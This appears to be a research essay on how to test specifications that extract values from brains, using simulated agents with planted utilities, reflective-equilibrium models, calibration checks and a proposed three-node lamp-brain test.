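The standard has to be part of the agent. If only the experimenter regards the smoking as an intrusion, nothing in the agent makes it one, and the procedure has the same problem as with the torn circuit. The added value must also be separable from the agent's other values. If the agent made its friends by sharing cigarettes, it would be unclear whether its standard counts the friendships as products of advertising, so the second answer would be unclear too.

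### Two standards and a smoker

Adding a second standard is an easy way to create conflicts. Suppose the agent wants to drop values it acquired from advertising but keep values it has held for more than 20 years. If it started smoking 30 years ago because of an advertisement, the first standard requires it to drop the value it places on smoking and the second requires it to keep it.

The table shows the result if the agent applies the standards in order and the earlier one overrides the later one when they conflict. A value that neither standard covers stays as it is.

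| Value | From advertising? | Held for | Advertising standard first | Longest-held standard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old friendships | No | 40 years | Keep | Keep |
| Running | No | 2 years | Keep | Keep |
| New gadgets | Yes | 1 year | Drop | Drop |
| Smoking | Yes | 30 years | Drop | Keep |

The first three rows can serve as tests, because the order doesn't affect them. A specification that dropped friendship or kept gadgets would be wrong about this agent on any reasonable view of what following the standards means.

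The smoking row has no right answer, because nothing planted in the agent gives either standard priority. If a specification returns "drop", that shows only that its rules give the advertising standard priority in such cases. The phrase "applied first" is also ambiguous, because the two entries for smoking would swap if later standards could overrule earlier ones.

A specification might try to settle the order by level. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes a proposal that sorts a person's preferences into levels by how far removed they are from ordinary choices, and combines them from the top level down. This gives the smoker's standards priority over its craving. But both standards are about which values to keep, so they are on the same level and the rule doesn't rank them.

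In Ku's specification, the outcome would depend on the agent's higher-order utility function. If satisfying the advertising standard is worth 3 and satisfying the other is worth 2, the futures in which the agent quits are more optimal. If both are worth the same, the two kinds of future are equally optimal. Assuming that they also tie on agential identity, the specification would favour the more likely kind, which for a smoker of 30 years is probably the one in which the agent keeps smoking. That result would come from Ku's decision to weight futures by their likelihood, not from the agent's standards.

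An experimenter can turn the smoking row into a test by giving the simulated agent a tiebreaker, such as a preference for judging values by their origin when standards conflict. The right answer is then to drop smoking, and the test shows whether the specification can find the tiebreaker and apply it.

Real people may not have a tiebreaker for every conflict. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* defines a complete resolution as extracting one consistent reward function from a single person's inconsistent preferences and values. Any procedure that guarantees this must sometimes, and perhaps often, settle conflicts that the person's own standards leave open. If five standards each favoured keeping or dropping a value at random, they would all agree about only 6% of values. A toy agent with one or two standards may therefore make uncontroversial cases look more common than they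 are in people.

### Reflection as a computer simulation

Ku's specification leaves open what people's higher-order preferences are, but Ku suspects that they amount to some form of reflective equilibrium. This method, widely used in ethics, adjusts particular judgements and general principles to each other until they fit. Philosophers have run computer simulations of it, which are the nearest thing to a test of the idealising step.

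Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, represent a topic as a list of sentences and the logical relations between them. The agent accepts some sentences as judgements, which the paper calls commitments, and adopts a set of principles as its theory. The model scores this combined state on three measures, each with a maximum of 1:

- **Account** is 1 − (*D*/*N*)², where *N* is the number of sentences, not counting negations. *D* increases by 1 for each judgement that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each implication that the agent has no view on.
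- **Systematicity** is 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*c*)², where *p* is the number of principles and *c* is the number of sentences that follow from them.
- **Faithfulness** is 1 − (*L*/*N*)², where *L* is the number of starting judgements that the agent has dropped or reversed.

The total is a weighted average of account, systematicity and faithfulness, with weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 in the main examples. The simulated agent picks the theory that scores best with its current judgements, then the judgements that score best with that theory, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. The result is a full equilibrium if no other state has a higher total and the agent's judgements are exactly what the theory implies.

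Beisbart and colleagues tested the model on seven abstract sentences. The first implies the third, fourth and fifth and contradicts the sixth. The second implies the fifth, sixth and seventh and contradicts the fourth. A stricter version of the smoker's problem has exactly this structure. Let the first sentence be "keep a value if and only if I have held it for more than 20 years" and the second "keep a value if and only if it did not come from advertising". The other five are judgements about what to keep:

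- a sweet tooth, long held but of unknown origin (third sentence)
- smoking, long held and from advertising (fourth)
- old friendships, long held and not from advertising (fifth)
- running, recent and not from advertising (sixth)
- jazz, not from advertising but with a forgotten starting date (seventh)

The paper's four cases then give these results.

| Case | Starting judgements | Standard in the best state | Smoking |
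|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keep the sweet tooth, smoking and friendships | 20 years | Kept |
| B | As in A, and accept the advertising standard | 20 years | Kept |
| C | Keep all five values | Either, with equal scores | Kept or dropped |
| D | As in C, but drop running | 20 years | Kept |

Case A could be used to test any program that implements the model. The agent gives up nothing, and a single principle implies all its judgements, so the best state scores 1 on every measure and would still be best with any other positive weights.

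In case B, the agent starts out accepting the standard against advertising and ends up rejecting it. To keep that standard, the agent would have to give up two starting judgements, about smoking and the sweet tooth, whereas rejecting it means giving up only one. This result depends on the model treating all judgements as equally firm. If the agent's conviction about advertising counted three times as much as each of its other judgements, the agent would keep the advertising standard and give up its judgement about smoking. Beisbart and colleagues say that the model could easily include such differences, but they left them out to limit the number of adjustable quantities.

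Case C reproduces the conflict between the smoker's standards. The two best states both score 0.992, and the program breaks ties at random. In the run the paper prints, the agent settles on the second sentence, so the smoker quits. If the tie had broken the other way, it would have kept smoking. The difference between C and D is also odd from the smoker's point of view, since its opinion of running determines whether it keeps smoking.

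The exact weights also matter. If faithfulness had a weight of 0.12 and systematicity 0.53, no full equilibrium would exist in case C. The best states would each keep one judgement that the theory does not imply, because the higher weight on faithfulness makes keeping one slightly better than giving up both.

An experimenter can use a theorem in the paper to find cases that don't depend on such details. If several sets of weights give the same best states, so does every mixture of them. The experimenter therefore only needs to check the most extreme weights that someone might reasonably choose.

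### How often the runs reach an equilibrium

Beisbart and colleagues ran 500 simulations with random starting judgements on the same seven sentences. The process ended in a best-scoring state in 95% of runs, and 75% of those states were full equilibria, so about 71% of all runs reached a full equilibrium. In another 500 simulations, which used the four cases above with random weights, the figures fell to 88% and 65%, or about 57% of all runs. They conclude that the core idea of reflective equilibrium can be stated consistently, which critics had doubted. They also consider much of the debate about the method premature. For example, whether it is too conservative depends on the weight given to faithfulness.

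*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) tests the original model and three variants on a much wider range of topics and weights. Two of the variants search only among states close to the current one, which makes larger topics manageable. Two, including one of these, score mismatches linearly instead of squaring them. The chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points* reports how often a run ended in a best-scoring state, and how many of the best-scoring states the process could reach.

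| Search | Scoring | Runs ending in a best state | Best states reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states (original) | Squared | 75% | 49% |
| All states | Proportional | 73% | 33% |
| Nearby states | Squared | 35% | 27% |
| Nearby states | Proportional | 54% | 14% |

As the number of sentences grew, a smaller share of the nearby searches' end states were best-scoring, which is discouraging because these searches are meant for large topics. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* also lists as a key finding that full equilibria were rather rare in all four versions.

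Reflection did not reliably remove contradictions either. According to the chapter *Consistency*, 54% of the original model's runs that began with inconsistent judgements also ended with them. With proportional scoring, the agent always removed the inconsistency if account had more weight than faithfulness, and never did if it had less. This is because keeping a misfit lowers the score by one fixed amount and giving it up lowers the score by another, so the same option scores better every time.

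Freivogel and Cacean conclude that they can't say which version is best overall because the results depend so much on the set-up. Someone using the model has to choose a version and weights to suit the context. In a value specification, the programmer's choice of weights could therefore decide whether a person's contradictory values survive reflection.

Agents that each reach an equilibrium may still disagree. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) presents a different model, in which every agent is guaranteed to reach one. The paper reports that it was surprisingly difficult for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria, even with many constraints on how the agents deliberated. This is a problem for an experimenter who wants to use one simulated agent's equilibrium as the correct answer for another with slightly different starting judgements,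 though not for a specification that lets people keep different values.

### The best state or the proper process

In these simulations, the experimenter can find the right answer without running the reflection process. The agent can accept, reject or leave open each of seven sentences, which gives only 2,187 possible sets of judgements, so a computer can score each set with every theory. The 95% and 75% figures come from comparing the process with an answer found by such a search. But the search uses the same weights as the process, so it can't show that the weights are right.

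It also assumes that the aim of reflection is to reach the best-scoring state. Beisbart and colleagues mostly take this view, but they point out an alternative, on which an agent's position is justified because the agent reached it by following the proper steps, wherever they lead. A run that stops short of the best-scoring state has failed on the first view, but may have given the right answer on the second.

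The same choice arises in testing Ku's specification. Suppose a simulated smoker applies its standards faithfully but stops at a set of values that a full search would improve on. An experimenter who planted the best-scoring values as the second answer would mark the specification wrong for returning the values the smoker reached. Before running the test, the experimenter has to decide which kind of idealisation the specification claims to perform and plant the answer that matches it.

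## How should a test be built so that passing it means something?

A specification can return the planted utilities because the test was easy. The experimenter may have built the agents on the specification's assumptions, or given the specification a short list of candidates that included the exact answer. Psychologists, statisticians and imaging researchers also test their methods on simulated data, and most of their precautions apply to value extraction.

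### Recovering parameters and models

Psychologists often fit mathematical models to people's choices. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) recommends trying the fitting on simulated people first. One check is parameter recovery, which means generating data from a model with known settings, fitting the same model to the data, and comparing the fitted settings with the known ones.

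In one simulation, 1,000 learners each chose 1,000 times between two slot machines, one paying out 20% of the time and the other 80%. The learners chose by softmax, and fitting recovered the noise parameter well only when its planted value was between about 1 and 10. Higher values produce almost identical behaviour, because a learner that knows the payouts picks the worse machine only about 2.5 times in 1,000 when the parameter is 10, and almost never when it is 20 or 40. A test that planted only values between 1 and 10 would miss this problem.

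Model recovery checks whether the fitting can identify the kind of agent that produced the data. Wilson and Collins simulated five kinds of agent, including one that pressed buttons at random, one that repeated its own past choices regardless of reward, and one that combined this habit with learning from rewards. They generated 100 data sets from each kind and fitted all five models to each one. The fitting identified the random agent every time but the combined agent only 30% of the time.

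Even so, when the random model fitted best, the agent was actually random only 54% of the time. About 185 of the 500 data sets must have received that label, and about 85 of them came from other agents. A value-extraction procedure could likewise label every goalless system "no goal" correctly but give the same label to many agents that have goals. The experimenter therefore has to report how often each verdict is right, as well as how often each kind of agent gets the right verdict.

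Fitting a model to simulated data can recover the planted parameters nearly perfectly. *How the self-concept structures social role learning*, a psychology study, simulated 200 data sets. The correlations between planted and recovered parameters were 0.948 and 0.996 for the best-performing model, and the fitting identified every model correctly. But Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a "best-case scenario", because the process behind real behaviour is probably much more complex than any model in the comparison.

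### Why one planted answer is not enough

Suppose an experimenter plants a number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then adds noise with the same standard deviation. If the noisy reading is *y*, a correct program gives a 95% interval of *y*/2 ± 1.39. Over many planted numbers, 95% of these intervals contain the planted number. But if the experimenter always plants 0, 99.4% of the intervals contain it, and if they always plant 2, 78% do.

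If a bug makes the program treat both variances as 10 instead of 1, its intervals will be more than three times as wide as they should be. They will almost always contain the planted number, so the faulty program will appear to do better than the correct one. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar example to argue against relying on a single planted value.

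Their alternative, simulation-based calibration, works as follows:

1. Draw a planted value from the prior and simulate data from it.
2. Have the program draw, say, 100 values from its posterior, the probabilities it assigns after seeing the data.
3. Count how many of the 100 are below the planted value. This is its rank, from 0 to 100.
4. Repeat many times and plot the ranks.

If the program is correct, all 101 ranks are equally likely, so each should occur about 99 times in 10,000 runs. A hump in the middle means the program overstates the uncertainty in its answers. A U shape means it understates that uncertainty, and a slope means its answers are biased in one direction. Talts and colleagues produced the U shape deliberately by planting values with a standard deviation of 10 and fitting them with a program that assumed a standard deviation of 1.

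A program that ignores the data and returns the prior passes the usual version of this check, because the planted value and the program's 100 values are all random draws from the same distribution. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, fix this by also ranking the values by how well they explain the data. The planted value usually explains the data better than draws from the prior do, so its ranks are no longer evenly spread.

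For value extraction, this suggests scoring a dummy procedure that uses no information from the brain and always returns the most common planted utility function. If a specification can't clearly outscore the dummy, the test provides no evidence that the specification reads values from brains.

Calibration across a wide prior is also weak evidence that a method works for one particular person. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, propose a version of simulation-based calibration that checks whether inference works for the data actually observed. An experimenter with a real person's record could similarly concentrate on simulated agents that might have produced it. But neither check would show that the person resembles any of these agents. Talts and colleagues say that their method checks only the computation.

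### The inverse crime

Researchers who reconstruct hidden objects from measurements call it an "inverse crime" to generate test data with the same model they use for the reconstruction. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) uses simple formulas to examine the problem. For example, suppose an instrument turns a hidden number *x* into a reading of *x* − 0.8*x*². If *x* is 0.8, the reading is 0.288. A program that uses the same formula can recover 0.8 exactly, while one that assumes the reading equals *x* returns 0.288, an error of 64%. Success with the same formula shows that the algebra is right but not that the formula describes a real instrument.

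Wirgin nevertheless defends the inverse crime, because it can reveal that a problem has several solutions. In this example, 0.45 also gives a reading of 0.288. A program that printed only 0.8 would look perfect, although it had no reason to prefer that answer. Value extraction has the same problem whenever several utility functions fit the data, so a test should require the procedure to list them all.

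A small mismatch between the model that generates the test data and the model that analyses it can undermine a good result. *Inferring laminar origins of MEG signals with optically pumped magnetometers (OPMs)* used simulations to test whether sensors on the scalp could show if a signal came from a deep or a shallow layer of the cortex. When the same model generated and analysed the data, one method was almost always right at four signal strengths. When the researchers moved the simulated sensors by about a millimetre and slightly shifted the possible sources, the method's accuracy fell to chance at three of the four strengths. They suspect that it had depended on a list of possible locations that included the exact sources. A different analysis, which compared signals within a small region, was unaffected.

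The two-option example at the start had this flaw because the planted difference of 1 was one of the observer's four candidates. Planting 1.3 would have been a better test.

Testing a program on data from its own model, known as the inverse crime, is still a sensible first step. According to *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of imaging with electric currents, a program that fails this test has a fault that needs diagnosing. The next step is to generate data with an independent model, using a finer mesh of points that the reconstruction program has no access to. *AdjointFlow* (2026) describes a check of this kind, in which a network was trained on data from one numerical method and tested on data from less accurate ones. The measurements differed by up to 10%. However, all these methods solved the same physical equations, so the check resembles rewriting a softmax agent in another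 programming language. A harder test would use an agent that doesn't choose by softmax.

### Choosing the agents

To avoid the inverse crime, one team should write the agents and another should run the specification. The first team should know what kind of input the specification takes but not how it defines value. Some of the agents should use planners outside the class the specification assumes, since a wrong assumption about the planner can reverse the inferred preference. Small quirks can also cause errors. When Wilson and Collins gave simulated learners a preference for the left-hand machine and fitted a model that left it out, they recovered the learning rate and noise less accurately.

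The set also needs decoys, such as a minimiser that works against its planted utility, a fixed routine that ignores its surroundings, and a random system with no goal. It should also include pairs of agents that behave identically but have different planted utilities. The specification should distinguish the two agents if their internal workings differ in a relevant way, and return the same set of possible values for both if the workings are the same.

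Testing brains of several sizes shows whether errors become more or less common as brains grow. To reliably distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 10%, an experimenter would need about 430 brains of each size. Larger brains also require a shortcut in the search for a decision algorithm, so the experimenter should use the same shortcut on the small brains, where its results can be compared with those of a full search. Otherwise, a rise in errors could come from either the larger size or the shortcut.

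The teams should choose several description languages before the test and run every agent in each. If the verdict changes with the language, it is undetermined, even if it matches the planted answer in one of them.

### Choosing the score

Suppose a person's planted utilities for 99 safe foods are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the utility of a poisonous mushroom is −10. Three procedures make different mistakes:

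- Procedure A gets every safe food right but gives the mushroom 1.1.
- Procedure B doubles every utility.
- Procedure C gets the favourite food and the mushroom right but reverses the order of the other 98.

An assistant uses each result to choose the person's lunch. The old buffet has all the safe foods and no mushroom. The new one has the mushroom but has run out of the favourite.

| Procedure | Average error | Pairs ranked correctly | Adjusted distance | Regret at old buffet | Regret at new buffet |
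|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 98% | 0.68 | 0 | 10.99 |
| B | 0.60 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.49 | 4% | 0.26 | 0 | 0.99 |

Procedure A has the smallest average error and ranks nearly every pair correctly, but an assistant that uses it poisons the person. The assistant picks the option with the highest estimated utility, so one large overestimate can matter more than a hundred correct answers. Regret at the old buffet is the same for all three procedures, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

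The adjusted distance comes from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020). It ignores differences in scale and potential shaping, which don't affect the best policy. For a single choice like lunch, it equals √((1 − *r*)/2), where *r* is the correlation between the planted and inferred utilities. Identical preferences score 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71 and opposite ones 1.

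This distance ranks the three procedures sensibly only because the calculation includes the mushroom. Procedure A would score a perfect 0 over the 99 safe foods alone. So the experimenter has to include every outcome an assistant might later bring about. Ignoring scale is also a mistake if the assistant will trade the person's utility against something with a fixed value, as in the earlier bad swap example.

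*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances that provably limit worst-case regret, relative to the range of utility at stake. Across 49,152 pairs of utility functions in small random problems, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for one of these distances and 0.778 for the one from Gleave and colleagues. This is a clear improvement, but it is still worth measuring regret directly. The new environment has to be one where different actions can have different results, because otherwise regret is always 0.

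The pass mark also has to account for guessing. Skalse and Abate point out that almost any two utility functions are close to unrelated, so a procedure that guesses will usually score near the middle of a scale that measures the distance between them. A score near the middle therefore doesn't mean that the procedure got half the values right.

Where the evidence leaves several answers open, the procedure should give a probability for each. Log loss can score these probabilities, and it penalises unjustified confidence. For example, the two agents with the torn circuit had opposite planted utilities but must get the same report. If the procedure assigns 50% to each utility function, its average log loss is 0.69. If it assigns 90% to one of them, it does well on one agent and badly on the other, and the average rises to 1.20.

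### A proposed test of a three-node brain

The design proposed below tests whether a specification like Ku's can find a brain's current preference. Three nodes are too few to include higher-order preferences, so the test doesn't cover idealisation.

Each of the seven brains has a sensor node that shows whether a lamp is on, a middle node that keeps its setting, and an action node that presses the lamp's switch. The experimenters set the lamp, let the brain take one step, and see whether it presses the switch.

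| Brain | When it presses | Planted preference | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Light-seeker | Lamp and middle node differ; node is on | Light | Light |
| 2. Dark-seeker | Lamp and middle node differ; node is off | Dark | Dark |
| 3. Tiring light-seeker | As brain 1, but never twice in a row | Light | Light |
| 4. Minimiser | Lamp and middle node match; node is on | Light | Same report as brain 2 |
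| 5. Reflex | Lamp is on; middle node has no effect | None | No goal |
| 6. Routine | Every other step | None | No goal |
| 7. Random | A coin toss decides | None | No goal |

Brains 2, 4 and 5 behave identically, pressing whenever the lamp is on. Switching the middle node reverses the behaviour of brains 2 and 4 but does not change brain 5's. Calling brain 5 goalless is a stipulation, because someone could say it has a fixed preference for the dark. Both teams therefore have to accept the stipulation before the test.

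Brains 2 and 4 become the same circuit if we swap the meanings of "on" and "off" in the middle node, so no procedure can tell from the circuit which one is the minimiser. The correct report for both is "dark if the brain serves its own preference, light if it works against that preference". The table gives only the verdict that assumes the brain serves its own preference, but reports on brains 1 and 3 should also include the reversed alternative.

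Brain 3 shows how one run would go.

The agents' designers assign a utility of 1 to a lit lamp and 0 to a dark one, and seal the record of these values. They then write out the complete rule the brain follows.

| Lamp | Pressed last step? | Middle node on (planted) | Middle node off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | No | Presses | Doesn't press |
| Off | Yes | Doesn't press | Doesn't press |
| On | No | Doesn't press | Presses |
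| On | Yes | Doesn't press | Doesn't press |

Before the handover, the testers replace the nodes' names with random letters and swap "on" and "off" in some nodes, so that the labels reveal nothing. The testers still identify the node that the lamp controls and the one that works the switch.

The other team runs the specification in three description languages. It can check every map from the eight brain states to eight decision states, so it doesn't need a search shortcut. The team still has to approximate Kolmogorov complexity, and it must choose the method in advance.

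With the middle node on, a brain that wanted light would press in the two situations where the lamp is off and not in the other two. Brain 3 matches this behaviour in three of the four situations. A brain that wanted dark would do the opposite, so brain 3 matches it in only one. A specification that favours rational agents should therefore rank "light" above "dark". But a plain mechanical rule fits every situation, so the specification might return "no goal" if it puts too much weight on an exact fit.

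To score the test, the teams open the sealed record. The correct report is that the brain prefers light by an unknown amount, because its behaviour doesn't depend on the size of the difference. To measure regret, an assistant sets a lamp that the brain can't control, in another room. It turns the lamp on if the verdict is "light", for a regret of 0, and off if the verdict is "dark", for a regret of 1. If the verdict is "no goal", it tosses a coin, for an expected regret of 0.5.

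Before the test, the teams agree that any of these results counts as a failure:

- The verdict on brain 1, 2 or 3 is the opposite of the planted preference.
- The reports on brains 2 and 4 differ, apart from the labels of the nodes.
- The reports on brains 2 and 5 are the same.
- The specification finds a goal in brain 6 or 7.
- It finds no goal in brain 1, 2 or 3.
- It states an exact size for a preference, or leaves out the reversed alternative.
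- Any verdict changes with the description language.

A procedure that guessed at random among "light", "dark" and "no goal" would get all seven verdicts right once in 2,187 attempts. One that always answered "no goal" would get three right, so a score of four or five would be weak evidence even without the list of failures.

If the specification passes, the agents' authors write new brains with four and five nodes, including planners whose mistakes are more misleading than brain 3's tiredness. If it fails, its designers can use the original seven brains to look for bugs, but they need new ones to test the revised version.

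## What would success or failure show about the full specification?

If a specification like Ku's gave the correct report on all seven brains, we would learn mostly about its code. We would know that its stages work together and return an answer, and that its definition is coherent enough to handle a few simple cases.

Ku's definition is long, and running it as a program could reveal gaps that Ku did not find while writing it. Ku recalls often finding that parts which had seemed easy to define needed more philosophical work first. These gaps became rarer as the code progressed, until Ku no longer found any.

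### Choosing the answer first

Engineers often test a program by choosing an answer and then constructing a problem that has that answer, which is called the method of manufactured solutions. Suppose a program should solve *u*′ + *u* = *f* for *u*, given *f* and the condition that *u* = 0 at *x* = 0. The tester chooses *u* = *x*². Then *u*′ + *u* is 2*x* + *x*², so the tester gives the program that expression as *f* and checks whether it returns *x*². If the programmer had left out the *u* term, the program would return *x*² + *x*³/3, which is about 1.33 at *x* = 1 instead of 1.

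A test problem can use *x*² even if nothing in the world behaves that way. Roache's *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* explains that test problems need not be realistic, because verification is a purely mathematical exercise.

The chosen answer has to exercise every part of the program. If the tester had chosen *u* = 3, the derivative would be zero, and a program that ignored derivatives would still return 3. Similarly, a program could pass the test on the seven brains even if its simulation of reflection was badly wrong.

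A planted utility function, like a manufactured solution, is an answer chosen in advance. With a manufactured solution, the engineer calculates *f* from the equation that the program is supposed to solve, so a wrong output can't be evidence against the equation. But an experimenter who plants a utility function chooses the right answer without using the specification's definition of value, so a wrong output may mean that the definition is wrong. A correct output shows that the definition agrees with the experimenter's account of a simple agent.

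### Why a pass is weak evidence about people

A definition that passes the test may still fail to capture human values, even if every definition that captured them would pass. Concluding from a pass that the definition captures human values is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) identifies the same mistake in claims about computer models. In its example, someone plans to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. Finding this person at home doesn't show that it is raining, because they might have decided to work on a sunny day.

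A definition that is wrong about people can also pass the seven-brain test. Suppose that under one definition an agent values whatever its strongest drive favours, and under another it values what it would still prefer after applying its own standards. If an agent has a single preference and no standards, both definitions return the same utility function. With correct code, both could pass, although they would give different results for many people.

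The experimenter could add an agent for which the two definitions give different answers, such as the smoker whose standards reject smoking. But the experimenter would have to decide which answer is correct, and choosing "abstain" assumes that the smoker's standards count for more than its craving. An experimenter who assumed the opposite would choose "smoke" and fail a specification that the first experimenter would pass. The test can't establish which assumption is right, because each experimenter scores the specification against their own.

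Oreskes and colleagues accept that successful predictions make a model more probable, especially if they are many and varied. But earth scientists can compare their predictions with measurements of the system they care about, such as by measuring the water level in a well to check a groundwater model. A toy test compares the specification's output with an answer the experimenter stipulated for a different kind of system.

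Adjusting a model until it fits weakens the evidence further. Some groundwater modellers tune a model on one part of their data and then check it against the rest. The check usually fails, so they adjust the model again. Oreskes and colleagues suggest that such a model has only "forced empirical adequacy". They cite a review of five studies that compared models' predictions with what happened later, in which none of the models had been accurate. A programmer who adjusted Ku's weights until the results were right for all seven brains would have a similar problem, because the weights might suit only those brains.

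### Finding the source of a failure

A wrong answer could come from the definition, an approximation, the code or the experimenter's description of the agent. A prediction depends on several assumptions at once, so its failure doesn't show which is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem. In *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism*, Jebeile and Ardourel discuss whether the problem is worse for computer simulations. They consider the philosopher Winsberg's argument that researchers can't separate verification from validation in practice.

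Separating them takes patience even in engineering. Pautz, in *Verification of Transport Codes by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, tested Attila, a program that calculates how radiation travels through matter. Several tests gave unexpected results, for different reasons:

- **The code was wrong.** Pautz traced some errors to the routines that read the input and others to the way Attila handled conditions at the boundary.
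- **The test was wrong.** Pautz had converted the manufactured problem into numbers too crudely, which hid how accurate Attila really was.
- **The expectation was wrong.** Pautz had believed that halving the grid spacing would divide every error by about eight. This was true only of averages over the whole problem, while other errors fell by a factor of four.

Pautz used many small tests instead of a few that covered everything. This saved computing time and made it easier to see which section of the code caused a failure.

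An experimenter could similarly investigate a value-extraction failure by changing one thing at a time. Suppose the specification returns "dark" for brain 3, the light-seeker that never presses twice in a row.

| Change | Keep the same | If the verdict becomes "light" |
|---|---|---|
| Another programmer writes the code again from the definition | Approximations and brain | The original code probably had a bug |
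| A better estimate of complexity replaces the crude one | Code and brain | The crude estimate was probably at fault |
| The designers rebuild the brain from their written plan | Code and approximations | The original brain didn't match the plan |

A mistake in the brain itself is easy to overlook. If the designers typed "match" where they meant "differ", brain 3 would press the switch when the lamp was on, and "dark" would be the right verdict on the brain they had built.

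If none of these changes affects the verdict, the definition is the most likely source of the error. The experimenter can check this by working out by hand what the definition implies for this brain, which is feasible because the brain has only eight states. Shah and colleagues isolated the effect of an approximation in a similar way, by replacing their neural-network planner with an exact one.

Changing one thing at a time can still mislead if two errors cancel out. Oreskes and colleagues point out that researchers often can't tell when this has happened. Suppose the definition wrongly ranks a 10-bit mechanical explanation of brain 1 above a 12-bit goal. A bug subtracts 3 bits from the length of every goal, so the program correctly reports "light". When a programmer fixes the bug, the program reports "no goal" instead, and the fix seems to have broken a working specification.

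Trying every combination guards against this. Two versions each of the code, the complexity estimate and the brain make eight runs. If every run with the corrected code gives the wrong verdict, the programmer should keep the correction and look for the fault in the definition.

### Which failures would remain at full scale?

If a specification is supposed to find the values of any agent that has them, it is refuted if it fails to identify the undisputed preference of a single toy brain.

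Ku's claim is narrower, because *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* describes a procedure for adult human brains. Ku could reasonably reply that a three-node brain is outside the procedure's scope. A failure on such a brain would then matter only if its cause were also present in people.

Some causes of failure would disappear as brains grew. Suppose an explanation that refers to goals needs 1,000 bits to describe a planner but saves 5 bits for every node in the brain. A mechanical explanation would be shorter for any brain with fewer than 200 nodes, so the specification would return "no goal" for every brain small enough for an experimenter to search. In a human brain, with about 86 billion neurons, the 1,000 bits would be negligible compared with the savings.

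The experimenter could test this explanation without a 200-node brain. The mechanical explanation's lead should shrink from 985 bits with three nodes to 975 with five. If the lead stayed the same or grew, the failure would probably remain in larger brains.

Software engineers also have to decide how much small cases can show. Alloy is a language for describing software designs, and its Analyser searches for counterexamples up to a chosen size to a claim about a design. According to Momtahan's *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy*, confidence in the result depends on the "small scope hypothesis" that most bugs appear in cases small enough to check. The hypothesis may hold for software bugs, but a definition of value might work for simple agents and fail for those complex enough to reflect or have conflicting standards.

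For some claims, a small model theorem gives a stronger guarantee by identifying a size at which finding no counterexample proves that none exists at any size.

For example, suppose a specification compares outcomes in pairs and always prefers one to the other. Its preferences might form a cycle, with A better than B, B better than C, and so on back to A. If there is a cycle of any length, then some three of the outcomes also form a cycle. So if the comparison between two outcomes never depends on which others exist, checking every possible set of three is enough to rule out all cycles.

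Ku's compromise between utility functions doesn't meet that condition, because it can change when the ontology splits one outcome into two. So success in a world with three outcomes would not rule out problems in a world with more.

### A flaw that three outcomes would have revealed

A flaw in Ku's proposal shows how a failure in a toy test can carry over to the full specification. The social welfare function in Ku's 2019 draft ranked outcomes from best to worst but didn't measure how much better one was than another. A reader asked how it would choose between the median outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed that the utility functions would have to rank lotteries, which assign a probability to each outcome.

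A test with three outcomes would have revealed the problem. Suppose an experimenter plants these utilities in two agents, Carol and Dan.

| Option | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Best outcome | 10 | 10 |
| Middle outcome | 9 | 1 |
| Worst outcome | 0 | 0 |
| Even chance of best or worst | 5 | 5 |

Carol and Dan rank the three outcomes in the same order, but Carol prefers the middle outcome to the gamble and Dan prefers the gamble. An assistant that knows only the order has to treat them alike, so whichever option it picks, one agent loses 4 units of expected utility. Turning the order into evenly spaced scores of 2, 1 and 0 wouldn't help, because the gamble and the middle outcome would then tie for both agents.

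More computing power or a larger brain would not fix this. Even a ranking of a million outcomes doesn't show whether the middle one is better than a gamble between the best and the worst. An AI would face such choices constantly, because it can rarely be certain what its actions will lead to.

Ranking lotteries supplies the missing information about how close the middle outcome is to the best for each person. Carol would be indifferent between the middle outcome and a lottery with a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst. Dan would be indifferent between the middle outcome and a lottery with only a 10% chance of the best and a 90% chance of the worst.

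The change also creates a design problem. Even three outcomes allow infinitely many lotteries, so an experimenter who reran the test with a rule that counts pairs of options to measure disagreement would have to choose how to weight the pairs.

The lamp test in the previous section would have missed the flaw. It has only two outcomes, and any gamble between them is better than one and worse than the other, so knowing their order is enough to make every choice correctly. A very small addition, a third outcome and one gamble, could have exposed the flaw.

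### How much should a result change the odds?

The effect of a result depends on how often a flawed specification would produce it too. By Bayes' rule,

new odds of soundness = old odds × P(result if sound) / P(result if flawed).

Here, "sound" means that the definition gives the right answer for simulated agents like those in the test. The figures in the table are invented, and the last two columns start from a 10% probability that the specification is sound.

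| Test | Sound one passes | Flawed one passes | Pass multiplies odds by | Failure multiplies odds by | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 0.25 | 12% | 3% |
| Hard | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 0.06 | 35% | 0.7% |
| Easy, with crude shortcuts | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 0.83 | 12% | 8% |

On the easy test, a failure divides the odds by four, but a pass raises them by only a fifth because nearly every specification passes. Most flawed specifications fail the hard test, so passing it is much stronger evidence.

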